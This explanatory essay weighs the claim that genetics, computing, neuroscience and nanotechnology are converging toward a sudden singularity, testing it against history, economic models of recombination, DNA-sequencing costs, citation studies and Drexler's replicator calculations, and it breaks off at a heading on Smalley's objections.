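# The convergence of genetics, computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology, and the claim that it leads to a sudden technological singularity

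## The four fields and the claim made about them

Genetics, computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology developed separately. Since the 1980s, some scientists and futurists have argued that these fields are merging, and that the merger will change what people can make. At present, carrying out a good engineering idea usually takes much longer than having it. They argue that once the fields have merged, good ideas will be scarcer than the means of carrying them out. Many of them expect the change to come abruptly, in an event they call a technological singularity, when technical change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting the future fail.

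### What the fields study

Genetics is the study of heredity, which is carried by DNA, a long chain molecule that holds the instructions for building and running an organism. Geneticists read a genome, the full set of an organism's DNA, by finding the order of its chemical units, called nucleotides. They can also write new DNA. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a reissue of the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book, describes how laboratories were already doing this in the 1980s. A machine anchors one nucleotide to a solid surface, bonds the next to the free end of the chain, washes away the leftovers and repeats the cycle, adding nucleotides in the order the operator has programmed. Errors become more likely as the chain lengthens, so geneticists discard the faulty chains and join the good short ones into whole genes, using bacterial enzymes that cut and splice DNA.

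Computing deals with step-by-step procedures that a machine can run, and with the machines that run them. Its practitioners read and alter computation itself. For example, a programmer can inspect a value inside a running program, change one line and try again within seconds. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that require thought when people do them.

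Neuroscience covers nervous systems, from single nerve cells to the whole brain. Researchers measure the activity of nerve cells by recording their electrical pulses with fine electrodes or by imaging the chemical changes that go with it. They alter that activity with drugs or electric current. They can also use light, mostly in animals, after genetically engineering the cells to make proteins that respond to it. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and today's implants reach only a tiny fraction of them.

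Nanotechnology is engineering at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Researchers use electron microscopes and very fine probes to see how atoms are arranged, and they change the arrangement by depositing thin films, by etching, or, slowly, by moving single atoms. Drexler used the word more narrowly. He contrasted "bulk technology", which handles atoms in vast numbers at once and in his account includes both flint axes and silicon chips, with a "molecular technology" that would control them individually. Most of what is called nanotechnology today is bulk technology in his sense.

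The smallest working parts in the other three fields are also nanoscale. A DNA double helix is about 2 nanometres wide, the gap that chemical signals cross between nerve cells is about 20 nanometres, and the finest features of a computer chip measure some tens of nanometres or less. An instrument good enough for one of these may well be good enough for the others, which is the simplest reason to think the fields might merge.

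### From 1959 to 2005

The usual starting point is a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) calculated that all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times, with each printed dot still 32 atoms across. If text were stored as code instead, at about 100 atoms per bit, every book in the world (10^15 bits, by Feynman's estimate) would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. Feynman also proposed that a set of remote-controlled mechanical hands could build a copy of itself at a quarter of the size, which could build another at a sixteenth, and so on, with more hands at every stage. Eventually, people might arrange atoms "one by one the way we want them", so long as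 the result was chemically stable. Feynman argued that no law of physics ruled this out and that people had not done it "because we are too big".

In the same talk, Feynman already described how the fields could help one another. He told physicists that the best thing they could do for biology was to make the electron microscope a hundred times better, because biologists could then answer many of their basic questions, such as the order of the bases in DNA, by looking. He also compared computers unfavourably with the brain, which recognises faces using microscopic parts that fit inside a skull. A computer that could do the same might have to be as big as the Pentagon unless its parts shrank. Feynman set no date for moving single atoms at will, and he called the work of building smaller and smaller mechanical hands "a very long and very difficult program".

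The talk gave no reason why progress would drive further progress. Six years later, the statistician I. J. Good supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He held that people would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, to design such a machine, so on his account this advance in computing depended on progress in neuroscience.

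In 1986 Drexler brought genetics and nanotechnology together by proposing that engineers use the protein machinery of cells to build tougher molecular machines. He expected that progress after that would be "swift and dramatic". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge then made "singularity" the common name for this sudden change. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. With any of these, the old rules might stop applying "in the blink of an eye".

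The idea of convergence entered science policy in 2002, when a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science under the abbreviation NBIC. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the best-known account of how this convergence would lead to a singularity. It devotes one chapter to "three overlapping revolutions" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (chiefly artificial intelligence), and another to reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil describes genetics as the intersection of information and biology, and nanotechnology as the intersection of information and the physical world. If he is right, progress in handling information should carry over to both fields.

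### Four premises and a conclusion

These authors had different interests, and none of them set the argument out in steps. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Convergence: the four fields increasingly share materials, tools and theories, so that progress in one speeds up progress in the others.
2. Fabrication: what people can make comes to depend on what they can imagine more than on technique.
3. Acceleration: technical capability grows ever faster.
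4. Suddenness: the change comes as a break and not as a gradual passage.

Therefore the scale of human intervention shifts suddenly. "Scale" here means how small a part and how large a system people can deliberately alter, and how fast they can do it.

The fabrication premise concerns how far human capabilities will extend, and the suddenness premise concerns how that extension will arrive. The conclusion needs something like both. Convergence and acceleration are mainly reasons for believing those two premises, and a person could give up convergence and keep most of the rest. Vinge's first route, for instance, needs only computers. Any of the premises can be true while the next is false, which is easy to overlook because each sounds like a reason for the one after it.

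Convergence can speed up a field without giving it the ability to fabricate things. If physicists build Feynman's better microscope, biologists who used to spend years inferring a molecule's structure can look at it directly, but seeing every atom brings them no closer to putting an atom where they want it. Drexler reported a subtler case from the 1980s. Biochemists could use gene machines to write the instructions and get cells to build any protein they could design, but they did not know how to design a chain that would fold into the right shape. They could imagine an enzyme that did a certain job and had the means to produce it, but they lacked a specification, a complete description of the thing to be made. Imagining, specifying and making are three separate abilities, but the fabrication premise treats them as one.

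To picture fabrication without acceleration, suppose every town has a machine that makes any object from a file, and a fixed number of designers each finish one file a month. People can have any object that has been designed, but new designs appear at a constant rate. Vinge considered a somewhat similar future, in which computer hardware becomes very powerful and then stops improving because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress".

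Even if all of Kurzweil's figures are correct, expecting a sudden break requires a further argument, because steady acceleration can produce similar totals. In the article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century was worth about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Another 20 years' worth would take 14 years, the next only seven, and the twenty-first century as a whole would bring about 20,000 years' worth. A pace that doubles every ten years gives a total of the same order, roughly 15,000, with each year about 7 percent faster than the one before. At that pace, the world of 2100 would be very different from that of 2000, but the change would not happen in any single year.

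### Altman's statement of December 2026

Heads of AI companies have lately begun to make the claim, which used to appear in futurists' books. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December 2026. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman expects the next generation of AI models to invent things that nobody could invent before, provided they have a great deal of computing power and "a data loop of some sort", meaning a way of learning from results. His examples ranged from video games and new chips to "space elevators or nanobots". A space elevator is a proposed cable from the ground into orbit, and nanobots are nanoscale robots, close to what Drexler had in mind forty years ago. Altman said that the order in which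 the inventions arrive would be unpredictable, but that the trend seemed certain.

In a longer version of the conversation, published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), Altman adds that most things the laws of physics do not forbid will prove possible. Feynman used the same test in 1959. It is a generous test, since physics permitted the electron microscope Feynman wanted, but somebody still had to work out the lenses.

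Altman runs a company that sells these models, and he attached no date to the forecast. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold that anyone could measure, and that Altman declined to make a confident prediction even about 2029. The one piece of evidence in the interview is the models' progress in mathematics. Altman said that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen in January 2026 what the models would be doing by December. This is evidence of very fast progress, but weaker evidence of a sudden break, because smooth progress can also surprise experts who misjudge its speed.

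Mathematics also needs no laboratory. When one of the hosts asked about biology and medicine, Altman said he expected large advances there too, but he had no strong sense of how much physical experiments would slow the loop, and he said specialists had given him widely differing forecasts. This is a considerable concession, because the nanobots he had just mentioned would also require physical experiments. Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, for reasons that include limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

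Altman also doubted the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. He was not very confident that the outcome would be good for people if a company simply let the process run, so he called for limits on how fast and how far it may go. Altman, a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", presented this conclusion with regret. A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, had proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become. It is less clear who would enforce such limits. Stanciuc describes an agreement among AI laboratories, while Sanders takes Altman to be asking governments to act.

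The stated purpose of the cap is to keep people able to understand what is happening and make good predictions about the future. If it worked, it would prevent a singularity in the sense of a point where prediction fails, so Altman is both forecasting a singularity and proposing a way to delay it. The delay need not be permanent, because the cap could rise as people become more intelligent. According to 凤凰网, Altman expects this to happen, perhaps through better explanations from machines, discoveries in biology or neural interfaces.

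## What convergence between the fields is and how far it has been measured

The abbreviation NBIC goes back to a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held in Washington on 3 and 4 December 2001. Eighty-one people from government, universities and industry took part, according to the ETC Group, a campaign group that monitors new technologies. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both on the foundation's staff, edited the results into the 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. The ETC Group called the idea of convergence the "Little BANG Theory", for bits, atoms, neurons and genes.

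### The 2002 report

Roco and Bainbridge based their case on four principles. The first, material unity, was that all matter, living or not, acquires its building blocks at the nanoscale, which makes that scale the natural place to join technologies. The second, transforming tools, was that work on the borders between fields was ready to produce instruments and methods that every field could use. The third, hierarchical systems, was that better mathematics and computers allowed people for the first time to understand nature, society and scientific research as closely coupled systems with many levels. The fourth was that people could improve human performance by combining all this. The proposals ranged from fast links between brains and machines to a new sense that would let a person take in a book all at once. The report also listed twenty things that people might achieve within about two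 decades.

The editors drew the four fields as the corners of a tetrahedron. Each of its six edges stands for a pair of fields, each face for three of them, and the space inside for all four. The drawing gives every field the same standing, but a short verse in the report, by a participant named W. A. Wallace, puts them in a sequence. It begins "If the Cognitive Scientists can think it / the Nano people can build it", and then has the biologists implement it and the computer specialists monitor and control it. It is odd that the ideas come from the cognitive scientists, since they study how people think and are no more likely than anyone else to think of an invention.

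Roco and Bainbridge also expected that progress could become "self-catalyzing", meaning that its products would speed up further progress. The tetrahedron fits this claim better than Wallace's verse, because the verse includes no feedback from the builders to the thinkers.

Kurzweil's three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, cover nearly the same fields as Roco and Bainbridge's convergence, but he links them through shared information rather than a shared material. He treats the brain largely as a source of designs for AI. *Reinventing humanity* describes two ways in which nanotechnology and AI might bring each other about. An AI that outthinks people could solve the remaining design problems of machines that build with molecules. Alternatively, nanotechnology could supply the computing hardware for such an AI, along with nanobots that scan brains in enough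 detail for engineers to copy how they work. Kurzweil expected the main advances in nanotechnology to come only a few years before those in AI.

These two accounts put different fields at the centre. New tools should spread mainly from nanotechnology if a shared material drives convergence, and mainly from computing if shared information does.

### From shared parts to control

Guchet and Legallais (2019), in *Nanotechnology and Bioartificial Liver Engineering*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the 2002 report in four steps:

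1. Everything real is, in the end, an arrangement of matter at the nanoscale.
2. Because matter is unified at that scale, the sciences should come together there and gradually take in every system, human ones included.
3. Technologies that handle the building blocks should let people alter and optimise the systems that consist of them.
4. The final purpose is to improve human performance, whether biological, psychological, cognitive or social.

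Few scientists would dispute step 1, at least about physical things. Step 2 is a recommendation about how to organise research, and step 4 is a choice of goal. The argument therefore depends on step 3, which step 1 does little to support. An engineer who knows that a liver consists of molecules still doesn't know which arrangement of molecules makes a working liver, how many to place, or how to keep the half-finished organ alive while building it.

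The liver is a fair test because its small-scale structure matters greatly. Liver cells line narrow channels that carry blood, and their functions vary along each channel with the local flow and oxygen supply. The cells interact with the material around them at the nanoscale. Guchet and Legallais follow iLite, a French project to build a bioartificial liver that works outside the body, a transplantable one, and a liver on a chip for testing drugs. They report that rebuilding a liver cell by cell, let alone atom by atom, is still impossible. The iLite teams instead make larger pieces separately (liver tissue, blood vessels, bile ducts) and then assemble them. To make the tissue, they place immature cells in a controlled environment with growth factors and rely on the cells to specialise and gather into small balls by themselves.

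Even this more modest plan ran into trouble when the gel beads, which the team had characterised well, broke down in the reactor for reasons nobody had yet found. Regulators do not allow the project's cell line to be used on patients, so if the method works, the team will have to start again with other cells. No one knows all the liver's functions or exactly how immature cells become liver cells. Nanotechnology can help at several points, for example with porous structures that remove toxins or patterned surfaces on which cells grow. But Guchet and Legallais judge that it has supplied convenient tools without giving the field its direction or concepts.

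A single project can't show that control through the parts is impossible, especially as many of its difficulties come from gaps in knowledge that may shrink. A gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, which British and American regulators approved in 2023, is evidence that such control is possible. Technicians cut the DNA of a patient's blood-forming cells at one chosen place, and the patient then makes healthier blood for years. A change a few nanometres across affects the whole body because the cell already reads DNA and the bone marrow already turns such cells into blood. Step 3 seems to hold where an existing larger system will carry a small change upwards, but it looks much weaker where engineers have to supply that system as well, as in iLite.

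Guchet and Legallais point out that Roco's 2011 review of ten years of the US nanotechnology programme no longer mentioned human improvement as the guiding vision, although convergence was still the aim.

### The European alternative

A European Commission expert group had objected to the American framing much earlier. Its 25 members, chaired by Kristine Bruland with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, delivered their report in July 2004. CORDIS's *The opportunities and challenges of converging technologies* quotes the group's definition, under which technologies and bodies of knowledge converge when they help one another towards "a common goal". On this view, the subjects that fields study are not enough to make them converge, because somebody has to choose the goal.

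The group therefore started by choosing the problems to work on. In *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004), it proposed that Europe run several separate programmes, each combining the fields its problem required. The examples were computer processing of natural language, the treatment of obesity, and "intelligent dwelling". Social scientists and others with a stake in the outcome would help shape the research from the start. The group wanted engineering "for the mind and for the body", such as devices with which people monitor their own health, whereas some Americans had proposed engineering of the mind and the body through implants. One of its 16 recommendations was to keep European research on converging technologies strictly separate from military ambitions for them.

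Nordmann's group listed "unlimited reach" among the likely characteristics of converging technologies and thought that even social interactions and emotional states might become things to engineer. It worried that people who expect a technical fix for every problem become complacent. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for a later EU project, people came to regard the group's concept as the official European approach, but several experts on the Commission's staff kept promoting largely unconnected ideas.

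The European definition describes iLite well. A medical need brought together specialists in biomaterials, cell culture, freezing techniques and computer modelling, fields that had developed largely independently. But the definition is so broad that it also covers the Apollo programme, which made many technologies serve one goal. A shared goal can keep fields working together for as long as somebody funds it, whereas self-catalysing progress would have to continue because each field's results made the next field's work easier.

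### Three things that resemble convergence

The concept closest to convergence is interdisciplinary work. Bainbridge and Roco (2006), in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, warn readers not to mistake the "great convergence" for the "mundane growth" of mixed fields such as astrophysics, biochemistry and social psychology. They expect a change of phase in science as a whole, at an apparently accelerating rate. They do not say how an observer would recognise this change, and earlier mergers were not always small. *Converging Technologies*, from STT, a Dutch foundation that studies technological trends, counts materials science and mechatronics (the combination of mechanical engineering and electronics) as past cases that also changed the structure of industries. Convergence differs from an ordinary mixed field in its effect on the parent fields. Astrophysicists use physics to understand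 stars, which is worth doing even if it does not make physics advance faster.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it and it keeps improving. Electricity is the usual example. Cheap electric motors let factory owners rearrange their mills. Electrical engineers gained customers from this but learned little about motors. If computing has the same relation to genetics and neuroscience, it will speed up those fields. That would be an important development, but there would be no feedback loop because progress in those fields would not speed up computing in return.

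The unity of science is the philosophical view that all the sciences rest on the same laws, or could share one framework. Bainbridge and Roco name the biologist E. O. Wilson's 1998 book on the subject, *Consilience*, as an influence. The view could be true without making research any faster. For example, chemists have known since the late 1920s that quantum mechanics governs the chemical bond, but they still find drugs largely by making molecules and testing them.

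### Weitzman's arithmetic of ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman offered the clearest explanation of why joining fields should speed them up. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats a new idea as a new combination of old ones. Its examples are plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get a better one, and Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in a light bulb before finding a filament that worked. Once an idea succeeds, people can combine it with all the others.

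A set of n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas have 4,950. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation, calculates what happens if 1 percent of pairs are useful and people test every new pair in each round. The table continues that example, rounding down at every step.

| Round | Ideas in stock | New pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
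| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

The number of candidates seems to grow little for several rounds, then rises very fast. If each test costs a million dollars, testing them all costs about 1.6 trillion dollars in round 5, less than a tenth of US output in 2020, and about 153 trillion in round 6, more than seven times that output. From then on, people have more candidates than they can ever try, and growth depends on how fast they can increase the resources for trying them. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by having ideas than by developing them into usable form.

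The same arithmetic applies to a merger of fields. Suppose the 100 ideas belong to four fields with 25 each, and people combine only ideas from their own field. Each field then has 300 pairs, for a total of 1,200. If the fields merge, all 4,950 pairs become available, including 3,750 that combine ideas from different fields. This is a large gain while ideas are scarce, and it brings the explosion forward. Once testing is the bottleneck, extra pairs only add to the backlog, and convergence would help only if it made testing cheaper or showed people which pairs to skip.

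Later models make the explosion in combinations look even less decisive. The economist Charles Jones built on Weitzman's insight by letting combinations differ in quality. In the essay's illustration, quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. When the best existing technique scores 1, about one new combination in six beats it, but when the best scores 5, fewer than one in three million does. The number of combinations explodes, but so does the difficulty of beating the best one. Under a range of assumptions these effects cancel out, leaving steady exponential growth. Jones assumes that sorting through the possibilities takes no resources, which is generous. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, whose model the same essay describes, doubt that even AI could keep sorting through them so easily. Just 266 ideas, combined in groups of any size, yield about as many combinations as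 there are atoms in the observable universe. They accept that AI could speed up innovation for a time, particularly by pointing researchers to knowledge they would otherwise miss.

In most industries it is hard to measure how much innovation is recombination, because nobody agrees on what the ingredients are. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measures it for small-molecule drugs, which chemists already break down into standard pieces called functional groups. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had, and as a recombination if it combines known groups in a new way. Among patented anti-allergic drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent were recombinations and 13 percent were novel, and the novel share fell over time. In 44 percent of all the new drugs, the company used at least one group that it had not used before and that another company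 had introduced.

When Teng fits a growth model to these data and then removes recombination, growth falls by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero. That result depends on the model. The counts are more solid, and they suggest that Weitzman's starting point is right for at least one class of drug. They also show that recombination can flourish within a single field, since allergy chemists kept finding new combinations of old components without needing neuroscience or nanotechnology.

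### One case: reading DNA

DNA sequencing, which determines the order of nucleotides in DNA, is probably the best example of fields helping one another. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which has tracked costs at the centres it funds, reports that sequencing a human-sized genome cost about 95 million dollars in September 2001, 7.1 million in October 2007, 7,700 dollars in October 2011 and 525 dollars in May 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 180,000 in under 21 years. Manufacturers have since advertised prices of around 100 dollars or less, though these usually leave out some of the costs the institute counts.

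The steepest part of the fall began around the start of 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. In the most common design, technicians fix the fragments to a glass surface and copy each one until it forms a small cluster. An enzyme then adds one nucleotide to every growing copy. Each of the four kinds of nucleotide carries a different dye and a chemical block that stops the enzyme from adding another. A camera photographs the surface, a chemical wash removes the dye and the block, and the cycle repeats. The order of the colours at each spot gives the sequence of the fragment there.

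Biologists supplied the copying enzyme, which they took from living cells and modified to accept the altered nucleotides. Chemists supplied the dyes and the removable block. The camera and optics came from physics and engineering, and later machines use surfaces with regular rows of tiny wells, made with methods borrowed from the chip industry. Computing supplied the programs that turn photographs into letters and work out where each short fragment belongs, usually by comparing it with a genome that geneticists had already assembled by older, slower methods. None of these would have been enough alone, since a camera that records a hundred million spots is useless without software to place the fragments.

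Neuroscience contributed to a rival design, nanopore sequencing, though it had no direct part in this one. In nanopore sequencing, a DNA strand passes through a protein pore about a nanometre wide and disturbs an electric current, and a program identifies the DNA's letters from the changes in current. Physiologists studying nerve and muscle had learned in the 1970s to measure the current through a single protein channel. All four fields therefore had some part in nanopore machines, although those machines account for little of the fall in the institute's figures.

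The fall was also very uneven. Between 2001 and October 2007 the cost halved about every 20 months. For the next four years it halved about every five months, and from then until May 2022 it took nearly three years to halve. So the new combination of techniques sharply accelerated the fall for about four years, after which progress was slower than it had been before 2007. The institute's figures leave out most of the later analysis, such as assembling the genome and working out what its variants mean. Those tasks did not get cheaper nearly as fast, and in many projects they became the bottleneck.

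### Measurements in papers and patents

In a chapter of Bainbridge and Roco's 2006 volume, Evan Michelson proposed five ways to measure convergence while it is happening: government spending, university programmes, alliances between firms, individual firms' expansion into new technologies, and citations between patents. Some of these are easy to inflate. Once a government offers money for converging technologies, scientists will describe their existing work in those words, and universities will rename courses. Patent citations are harder to inflate, and because they have a direction, they can also show whether knowledge flows both ways between two fields.

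Citations in scientific papers allow a similar test over a longer period. *Is Science Becoming More Interdisciplinary?* (2009), by Alan Porter and Ismael Rafols, compared articles from 1975 to 2005 in six areas, including neuroscience, biotechnology and electrical engineering. Its index measures both how many disciplines an article cites and how far apart they are. For each pair of disciplines, counted in both orders, the index multiplies their shares of the article's references by the distance between them, then adds up the results. An article that divides its references equally between two close disciplines (distance 0.2) scores 0.1, and one that divides them equally between two remote disciplines (distance 0.8) scores 0.4.

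Between 1975 and 2005, the number of disciplines cited by an average article rose by about 50 percent, and the number of co-authors by about 75 percent. The index rose by only about 5 percent in most of the six areas, because the additional fields scientists cited were mostly close to their own. One would expect this from the ordinary growth of interdisciplinary work, and it is hard to reconcile with the great convergence that Bainbridge and Roco thought was already under way. However, the data end before cheap DNA sequencing and well before modern AI.

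Alexander Petersen, Mohammed Ahmed and Ioannis Pavlidis studied brain science over a later period in *Grand Challenges and Emergent Modes of Convergence Science* (2021). They distinguished papers that mix subjects from papers that bring together researchers from different kinds of department. Papers that did both received about 16 percent more citations than papers that did neither. But the kind that was becoming more common, by roughly 3 percent a year, mixed subjects without mixing departments. Petersen and colleagues call this a shortcut, because their data suggest that combining distant subjects requires people trained in each. The extra citations may partly reflect larger teams or more fashionable topics. Citations also measure attention, not whether a paper speeds up work in another field, so the result tests the convergence premise only indirectly.

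For computing, the direction of influence matters most, and there is little evidence of other fields influencing it in return. Morgan Frank and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019), traced references to and from AI papers since 1950. Early AI researchers drew heavily on outside subjects such as philosophy, while modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. Other fields had not increased their citations of AI in proportion to its growth. They have certainly used AI more since 2019, which increases computing's influence on them without increasing their influence on computing.

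Citations understate some of the influence between fields, because researchers rarely cite the instruments they use or old ideas that have become common knowledge. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as a simplified account of nerve cells, and studies of the visual system later influenced the design of networks that recognise images. Genetics has provided computing with large datasets and interesting problems, but it has not improved processors. Computing and nanoscale engineering are the only pair in which each field has strongly advanced the other. Smaller transistors make faster computers, and engineers use those computers to design the next chips and to simulate the optical processes that print them. When Bainbridge and Roco wrote, some transistors were already only 50 nanometres wide, and chipmakers had been using computers to develop faster ones for decades with very little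 help from genetics or neuroscience.

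## Whether making could come to depend on imagination alone

Computing and nanoscale engineering have helped each other for decades, yet the chips they produce together are still among the hardest objects to make. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) cites an estimate that the most advanced transistors cost ten billion dollars per kilogram, while silicon, their main material, costs less than two dollars. Nearly all the difference pays for the knowledge, equipment and labour needed to arrange the material correctly. According to the fabrication premise, this difference will shrink until people are limited mainly by their ideas of what to make.

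### Four questions about making

Whether people can have an object depends on four questions:

1. Does physics allow it to exist?
2. Can anyone specify it, that is, describe it completely?
3. Can anyone build one?
4. Can anyone build many of them cheaply?

Physics forbids a perpetual motion machine, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could specify, build or afford one. Physics clearly allows a human liver, but nobody can describe one completely. Physicists have specified and built LIGO, an American observatory for gravitational waves. Its precision is equivalent to measuring the distance to Alpha Centauri to within the width of a hair, but it is so expensive that the world has only a handful of such instruments. Physics allows a paper clip, and people can specify, build and afford one.

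If making were "limited only by imagination", people could specify, build and mass-produce anything physics allowed. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, described the idea in roughly these terms before attacking it. In remarks reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he spoke of tiny robots that could make copies of themselves and "virtually anything else that can be imagined".

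Drexler, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, was more careful. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers, the molecule-placing machines he proposed, "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His example was a structure that, like a stone arch, collapses unless every piece is in place, but has no room for scaffolding. He thought few useful objects would have this problem.

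### Drexler's argument from cells

Drexler starts from the living cell, which contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order given by genetic instructions. In a 1981 paper, he pointed out that other proteins act as motors, pumps, cables and conveyor belts. Since cells exist, physics must allow molecular machines, including machines that build more of their own kind. They can also be fast. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids per second, while a tabletop instrument takes two and a half minutes to add one.

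Few critics now dispute this. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey sympathetic to Drexler, Freitas and Merkle (2004) note that more recent critics accept that biological machines exist but deny that machines made of other materials could do comparable work. The cell is weaker evidence that they could. Birds proved that objects heavier than air can fly, but aeroplanes fly on different principles, and machines built to flap like birds are much less capable.

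Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions, so a molecule may react at any spot that is reactive enough. Drexler proposed carrying a reactive molecule to one chosen spot and pressing it into place, which he called mechanosynthesis. The assembler in *Engines of Creation* is a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring it molecules, and a tape with a pattern of bumps controls the arm and changes the tool at its tip.

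A single arm is too slow to make large things. Placing a million atoms per second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of diamond. Drexler therefore needed vast numbers of arms, and the only affordable way to get them was to have the machines build one another. Freitas and Merkle argue that self-replication would bring the manufacturing cost of most products down to that of wood or wheat, which are cheap because they come from things that copy themselves. The comparison is good, although farmers get cheap wheat by accepting what wheat plants make.

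In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler described a different machine, a desktop factory that would make about a kilogram of product per hour. Its smallest devices would join molecules into blocks, larger ones would join the blocks into components, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler as saying that only ten levels of assembly would separate cars from molecules. If each level joins a thousand pieces, ten levels can combine 10^30 pieces, more than the roughly 10^28 atoms in a one-tonne car. The factory could also build more factories, so it kept the economic advantage of self-replication without free-floating robots.

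### One copy every thousand seconds

The best-known calculation in *Engines of Creation* estimates how quickly a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals could copy itself. As Freitas and Merkle quote it, Drexler added up the atoms in the replicator's arms, tape readers, chemical processors and simple computer, and got less than 150 million. He then assumed a billion, to leave a margin. Working at a million atoms per second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

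Every copy also makes copies, so the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which gives 36 doublings and 2^36 replicators, or about 69 billion. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 new ones after the same time. The table also gives the replicators' total weight, assuming they consist of carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total weight |
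|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 18 | 262,144 | 5 billionths of a gram |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15 hours | 54 | 18 million billion | 360 grams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 74 billion billion | 1.5 tonnes |

The arithmetic is right and supports Drexler's statement that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, but that statement rests on many assumptions.

Every replicator needs a steady supply of suitable molecules. In a related example in Freitas and Merkle, the replicators sit in a "special chemical bath" that provides both fuel and raw material. To double once more after the last row of the table, they would have to absorb 1.5 tonnes of it in 17 minutes, and it would have to reach the replicators in the middle. Somebody must also make the chemicals. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the computer scientist argues that bacteria are not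 self-sufficient either, because they rely on the food web around them, and that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly.

The replicators must also get rid of heat. Suppose each atom gives off one electronvolt when it bonds, less than a third of the energy in a bond between two carbon atoms. The 1.5 tonnes of replicators would then produce about 12 megawatts of heat while copying themselves, about the same as 4,000 electric kettles. A design that recovered most of this energy would run cooler, but engineers would first have to develop one.

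A copy has a billion atoms, so even rare errors matter. If the arm misplaces one atom in a million, the average copy has a thousand faults. At one in a billion, about 37 percent of copies are perfect, and at one in ten billion, about 90 percent. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a calculated positional error rate of one in 10^15, which would leave one fault per million copies, but nobody had built the arm to which that calculation applies.

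Above all, the example assumes that somebody has a design. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix acknowledges that even the basic fabricator had no complete design, nor a complete list of its characteristics. Szabo suggests that a workable design may not exist, because building only with diamond-like parts leaves fewer possible designs, and perhaps no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice.

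More detailed work also led to slower estimates of copying speed. J. Storrs Hall, another proponent, calculated in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that a simple system would need 10^11 motor steps to reproduce, which would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The arm in Hall's design takes very small steps to keep its position steady, so it completes only about a hundred reactions per second. The population would need sixty generations, or 69 days, to reach 10^20 reactions per second, enough to deposit about seven grams of carbon an hour.

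A hundredfold slowdown only slightly weakens the fabrication premise. Even at one copy a month, the descendants of one billion-atom replicator would weigh more than a tonne within six years. The slowdown does more to weaken the claim of suddenness, because an industry that grows over several years gives people time to notice and respond.

### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's replies

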